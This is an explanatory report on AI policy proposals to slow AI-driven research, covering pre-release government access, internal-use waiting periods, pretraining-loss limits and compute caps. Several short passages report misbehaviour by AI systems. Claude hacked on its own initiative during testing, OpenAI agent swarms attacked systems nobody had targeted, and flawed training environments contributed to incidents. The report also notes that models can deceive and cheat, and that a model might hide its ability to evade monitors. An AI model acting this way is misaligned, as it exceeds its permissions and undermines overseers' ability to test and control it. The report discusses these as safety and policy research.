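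The plan that Axios mentioned comes from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". General release might come later still. The framework applies to models that the director of the National Security Agency designates for their advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The order does not limit how developers use a model internally, and it rules out a licensing requirement.

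Giving the government 30 days of access does not necessarily delay a model's release by 30 days, because developers already spend weeks testing a model before launch and government testers can work at the same time. A longer period would have been harder to fit within that testing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. About two months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Mythos 5. If both models had waited 90 days, the second would have been ready before the first was available to anyone outside the government and the company.

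Outsiders can't easily check how the framework works in practice. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The paper considers the framework voluntary in name only. The June hold supports that view, because any developer thinking of refusing to cooperate has seen what the Commerce Department can do with export controls. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) also objects to the secrecy. Without a record of when each model entered and left government testing, outsiders can't calculate how much delay the framework causes.

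### Why withholding Mythos Preview widened the gap

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, it said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. The public had no comparable model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

A voluntary hold of this kind widens the gap between the models a developer has and the models everyone else has. Suppose a company improves its models at a steady pace and normally releases each one a month after finishing it. Its researchers are always a month ahead of the public. If the company starts waiting four months, they are four months ahead, but their work doesn't slow down. If AI is speeding up their research, they also make more progress each month, so the gap in capability grows even if the wait stays the same.

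Anthropic narrowed the gap between Mythos Preview and its public models by continuing to release weaker models. Opus 4.8, the best public Claude model just before Fable 5, scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, 8.6 points below Mythos Preview.

One company also can't withhold a capability for long if its competitors are close behind. In June, four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while generating about a third as much text.

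Holding a model back can also slow research by taking up staff time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. Gizmodo reports that from early April it also assigned many employees, including around 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. Some of these people would otherwise have worked on products rather than research, and Anthropic has not published how much research it gave up. The computing such work uses is easier to judge. Before GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI used about 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks against the model's safeguards, equivalent to running 1,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 29 days. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

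Gizmodo also reports that Anthropic stopped external evaluations and briefly paused its own tests after Claude carried out hacks on its own initiative during testing. Meanwhile, the company closed holes in its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where it runs tests. A pause in testing holds up research only if researchers are waiting for the results, but it could delay a release for much longer if the company won't launch a model it hasn't evaluated.

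### Laws that require reports

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to write things down, report them or let others check them.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Document models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
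| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these duties requires a developer to wait a set time before using a model in its own research. Rules that would require this have only been proposed.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a delay before internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company that promised to finish certain tests before giving a model to its researchers would have to finish them. But the company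 decides what to promise, and the review it chooses could take as little as an afternoon.

The EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market, and exempt research, testing and development before that point. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Either step would affect customers much as the June hold did, while the company's researchers continued their work.

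In mid-2026, a US developer's foreign staff lost access to a model because of export controls, which are much older than AI laws and were not written for this purpose. Governments that want to delay internal use may already have stronger powers than their AI laws give them, but those powers are crude. Lutnick's order restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with how much a model speeds up research.

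### How slowly earlier technologies spread

New technologies can spread slowly even when no regulator delays them. The best-known example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920.

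At first, many factory owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines to suit the work instead of lining them up along a shaft, and they could build lighter, single-storey factories. Few were willing to tear down a working factory, so most waited until their old buildings wore out or their business expanded.

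Other technologies have also been adopted slowly. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of new methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. Products can spread only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, however quickly the methods improve. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now old, but it shows that counting users can overstate how much people use AI.

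Narayanan and Kapoor also see a limit on how fast products can be developed. When mistakes could do serious harm, developers have to learn from real use, and they can expand that use only as the product proves safe. Self-driving cars needed years on the road for this reason. More computing power does not remove the need for real use.

This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and factories but weaker for the software loop, which depends on a few thousand people at a handful of companies. These people understand the technology, build their own tools and can usually repeat an experiment that an AI agent has spoiled. They also don't need permission from a customer or a professional body to change how they work.

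### Inside AI companies, adoption took months

OpenAI's figures show how quickly such people can change. In the six months before July 2026, its internal use of AI agents, measured by the amount of text they processed, grew about 22-fold, doubling roughly every six weeks. The share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold, so it must have been below 1% at the start of the year.

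OpenAI acknowledges that these figures do not measure progress. An agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more text than one that answers a question, so the total can rise sharply without AI doing a correspondingly larger share of the research. The 100-fold growth also can't continue. If coding models already use a few percent of research compute, even modest growth for another two or three years would leave noticeably fewer chips for experiments.

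The figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that an organisation can switch from one model to the next within weeks. The researchers already had the tools and were used to delegating work, so they only had to replace the model. Most of the adoption lag probably comes the first time an organisation rebuilds its work around AI. A developer that has done this once should benefit almost immediately from each later model, so any official delay to internal use would set it back more than it would a slower organisation.

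Even AI researchers may not yet have reorganized their work around AI, much as early factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the belts. By October 2026 AI had taken over much of the coding at Anthropic, but people still made most of the decisions about what to try. A research group that let AI agents choose, run and judge experiments would need different tools, different ways of sharing chips and new checks on the results. No company has published how long such a change takes.

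Chip design has moved more slowly. Google announced a single circuit change by AlphaEvolve and within about a year was using the agent regularly in TPU design. That is fast compared with electrification, but Google makes both the chips and the AI. Other chip designers depend on models they can buy, and a mistake that reaches the factory delays them by months, so they have good reason to check an agent's work more thoroughly than a software researcher would. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better here, and better still to the factories and electricity grids that the hardware loop also needs.

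Unpredictable holds could lengthen the lag for customers. Fable 5 had been available for three days when customers lost access, and they could not know whether it would be gone for a week or a year. A company has less reason to rebuild its work around a model that a letter to the developer can remove overnight. Anthropic called for rules that would give users more certainty about access, which would also help it sell to them. An AI developer's American researchers did not face this uncertainty, because the order never applied to them.

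## Proposals to slow the loop on purpose

In autumn 2026, the leaders of some AI companies began to propose rules to slow AI-driven research. They call this "pacing the frontier", meaning limits on how fast the leading developers advance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over machines across the whole internet.

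Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study such behaviour. He believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if researchers spent that time on making AI behave as intended.

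Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do. They could check whether a company keeps its promises, but they wouldn't slow anything themselves. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with countries such as China.

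### A wait before internal use

Amodei became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for frontier developers that includes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

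A compulsory internal-use delay would stop researchers from using a finished model to develop its successor until a waiting period ends, though they could keep using the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new generation of models.

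Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the extra year or two he wants. If the delay kept growing linearly from their two results, gaining one year would require a wait of about six months per model.

Developers would have other ways around the rule. They could improve a model in many small steps, none of which counts as a significant advance, or give researchers an unfinished version before the waiting period starts. The law would need to cover both. Evaluators could check access records to see who used which model, but would find it harder to judge what the work was for. Under Anthropic's own version of the wait, staff can use the new model for safety and security, but a researcher who uses it to repair a faulty training task may make the next model both safer and more capable.

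### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No developer would train past a limit until the field had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, which is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, and new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. The lowest loss OpenAI has published is about 0.76. At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would reach that range roughly five or six months after the model that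 scored 0.76.

A limit on loss would stop developers from using better methods and more chips to build a stronger base model. They could still look for better methods and improve finished models through reinforcement learning.

A limit on loss is attractive because developers can measure loss during pretraining, so the limit could take effect before the model is finished. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers this to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

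Average loss per piece of text can't be compared directly across companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces with an average loss of 0.91, and another splits it into 130 pieces with an average loss of 0.70. Both have a total loss of 91, so they predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 0.75 per piece would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was easy and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.

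Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, because $-\log 0$ is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones may exist. Auditors might therefore have to read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether it has hidden abilities. Even then, it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is cheating or a real innovation.

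### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the most important being that it does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores on Anthropic's AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
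|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also thinks developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards) and evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. Anthropic also replied,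 according to Lorica, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on loss is not enough. They think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even better systems. They see this as a reason to add other limits, but they support Pachocki's proposal even as it stands.

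Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks this tracking could work with Amodei's waiting period.

Kaplan's measures would close the gap left by reinforcement learning, but each is harder to use as a limit. Developers can measure a model's finished capability only once the model exists. A model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability in a test. The speed-up of research is closest to what people worry about, but even with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A limit set at 2 would be very hard to enforce with measurements that imprecise.

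### Limits on research compute

Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider restricting research compute, because chips for experiments explain so much of Anthropic's acceleration. With Greenblatt's weights, if AI made researchers four times as productive, algorithms would improve about half as fast under a fixed cap on research chips as they would if the company also quadrupled those chips.

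A cap on research compute limits how many ideas developers can test. They could partly make up for it by using more AI labour, choosing experiments better or running smaller ones. The table shows how fast algorithms would improve after a cut in compute, compared with before, and how much faster staff would have to work to offset the cut. It uses the range of weights that Greenblatt considers plausible.

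| Weight on compute | Pace after halving compute | Staff speed-up needed | Pace after cutting compute to a tenth | Staff speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 1.3-fold | 0.50 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.8-fold | 0.35 | 6.6-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 5-fold | 0.20 | 215-fold |

AI could soon make up for even a drastic cut in compute under the lowest weight on compute, but would struggle to make up for a halving under the highest. A regulator would therefore have to set a limit without knowing, even roughly, how much it would slow research. If large experiments are essential, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, a cap would slow research more than the table implies.

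A fixed cap also gets weaker over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with each chip. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold research back by the same amount.

Evaluators inside a company could check a cap on research computing by comparing the company's records of computing jobs with the number of chips it owns or rents. Chips are easier to count than ideas, but the evaluators would still have to decide which jobs are research. Reinforcement learning for a new product can also be an experiment, and a coding agent running on chips meant for customers may be working for the company's own researchers. Safety research needs chips too, so a cap on all research could slow the work that the delay was meant to allow time for.

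In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman ranks compute caps first and deployment lags second among ways to slow down. He objects to limits on finished models because research into better methods continues in the meantime, and someone could steal the results.

### The case against slowing down

The most direct objection is that people would have to wait longer for AI's benefits. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a rule delays a cure by four months, people who could have been saved will die in that time.

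He answers that slower progress would still be fast, and that a serious accident would do far more harm than the delay. The effect on users also depends on what a rule delays. If it delays internal use of a new model, hospitals and laboratories can keep using existing models and may even get the new one, so they lose only the benefits of later models. A delay to public release keeps the new model from them immediately.

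Competitors who don't join are a harder problem. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law covering all of them would mostly solve this within the United States, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days is right and Chinese developers kept their pace, a 60-day rule would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead.

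Amodei would respond by combining pacing with tighter export controls on China, and he rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues from the same short lead that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which the lead cannot provide. Under this proposal, American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

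According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. A pause would stop every part of the loop at the developers it covered, but it would also give the largest advantage to any developer it didn't cover.

A limit may postpone some progress rather than prevent it. Suppose a limit on loss stops new pretraining for a year while researchers make training three times as efficient. When the limit ends, the next model benefits from the whole improvement. Larsen and colleagues call such a reserve an overhang, and they point out that almost every proposal creates one. A compute cap leaves chips that a company can move back to research, and a delay before internal use leaves finished models that it can start using.

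Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. A regulator could also lift the limit gradually. Unused algorithms are the most worrying kind of overhang because a competitor can steal them far more easily than a building full of chips. For this reason, they would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods along with pretraining itself.

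A single limit may also be unfair to some developers. A limit on loss affects a company that relies on better base models sooner than one that relies on reinforcement learning. Using several measures, as Kaplan suggests, would reduce this problem. A waiting period is also uneven, since it slows a company whose researchers depend heavily on AI more than one whose researchers mostly work without it. This is partly intended, because the rule is meant to slow the companies with the strongest feedback loops.

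Some critics distrust the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call may be sincere but thinks it would also serve the leading companies' strategic interests. Amodei has since asked for a binding law under which outside testers could block both releases and internal training. This answers the objection to self-policing better than the one about self-interest, because a limit on all companies would still protect whoever was ahead when it began.

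There is also no agreed test for when to speed up again. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Pachocki's milestone would at least give researchers a definite goal, but a better monitor could still miss misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

### What developers have agreed to

As of early December 2026, no agreement required more than one company to limit its pretraining loss, its research compute or its internal use of new models. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed Amodei's September call within hours, Parekh reports, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and the US government called it a hoax. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the field will agree on common limits.

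The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to take steps similar to embedded evaluation and to develop safety standards. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreement delays a model. Kaplan's offer to share data with OpenAI and others could help companies agree on a measure, which they would need before agreeing on a limit.

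Only Anthropic has announced delays of its own. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. It has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse.

At the research speeds in the earlier example of a single hold, the 14-day wait would put Anthropic's research about four days behind. A model arriving six weeks late would put it about 11 days behind, or perhaps less, because researchers can use the extra weeks to improve the training run. The release pause doesn't directly slow research.

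The 14-day wait has attracted the most criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. The six waits would total 84 days, and research would continue during all of them. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that may get longer, and says even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

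Moving staff could slow Anthropic more than the wait does. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior research leaders. If it had 1,000 people working on capabilities and lost 100 of them, its algorithms would improve about 6% more slowly, according to Greenblatt's formula. Over six months that would be a delay of about ten days, and unlike the delay from the wait, it would keep growing until those people returned or Anthropic replaced them.
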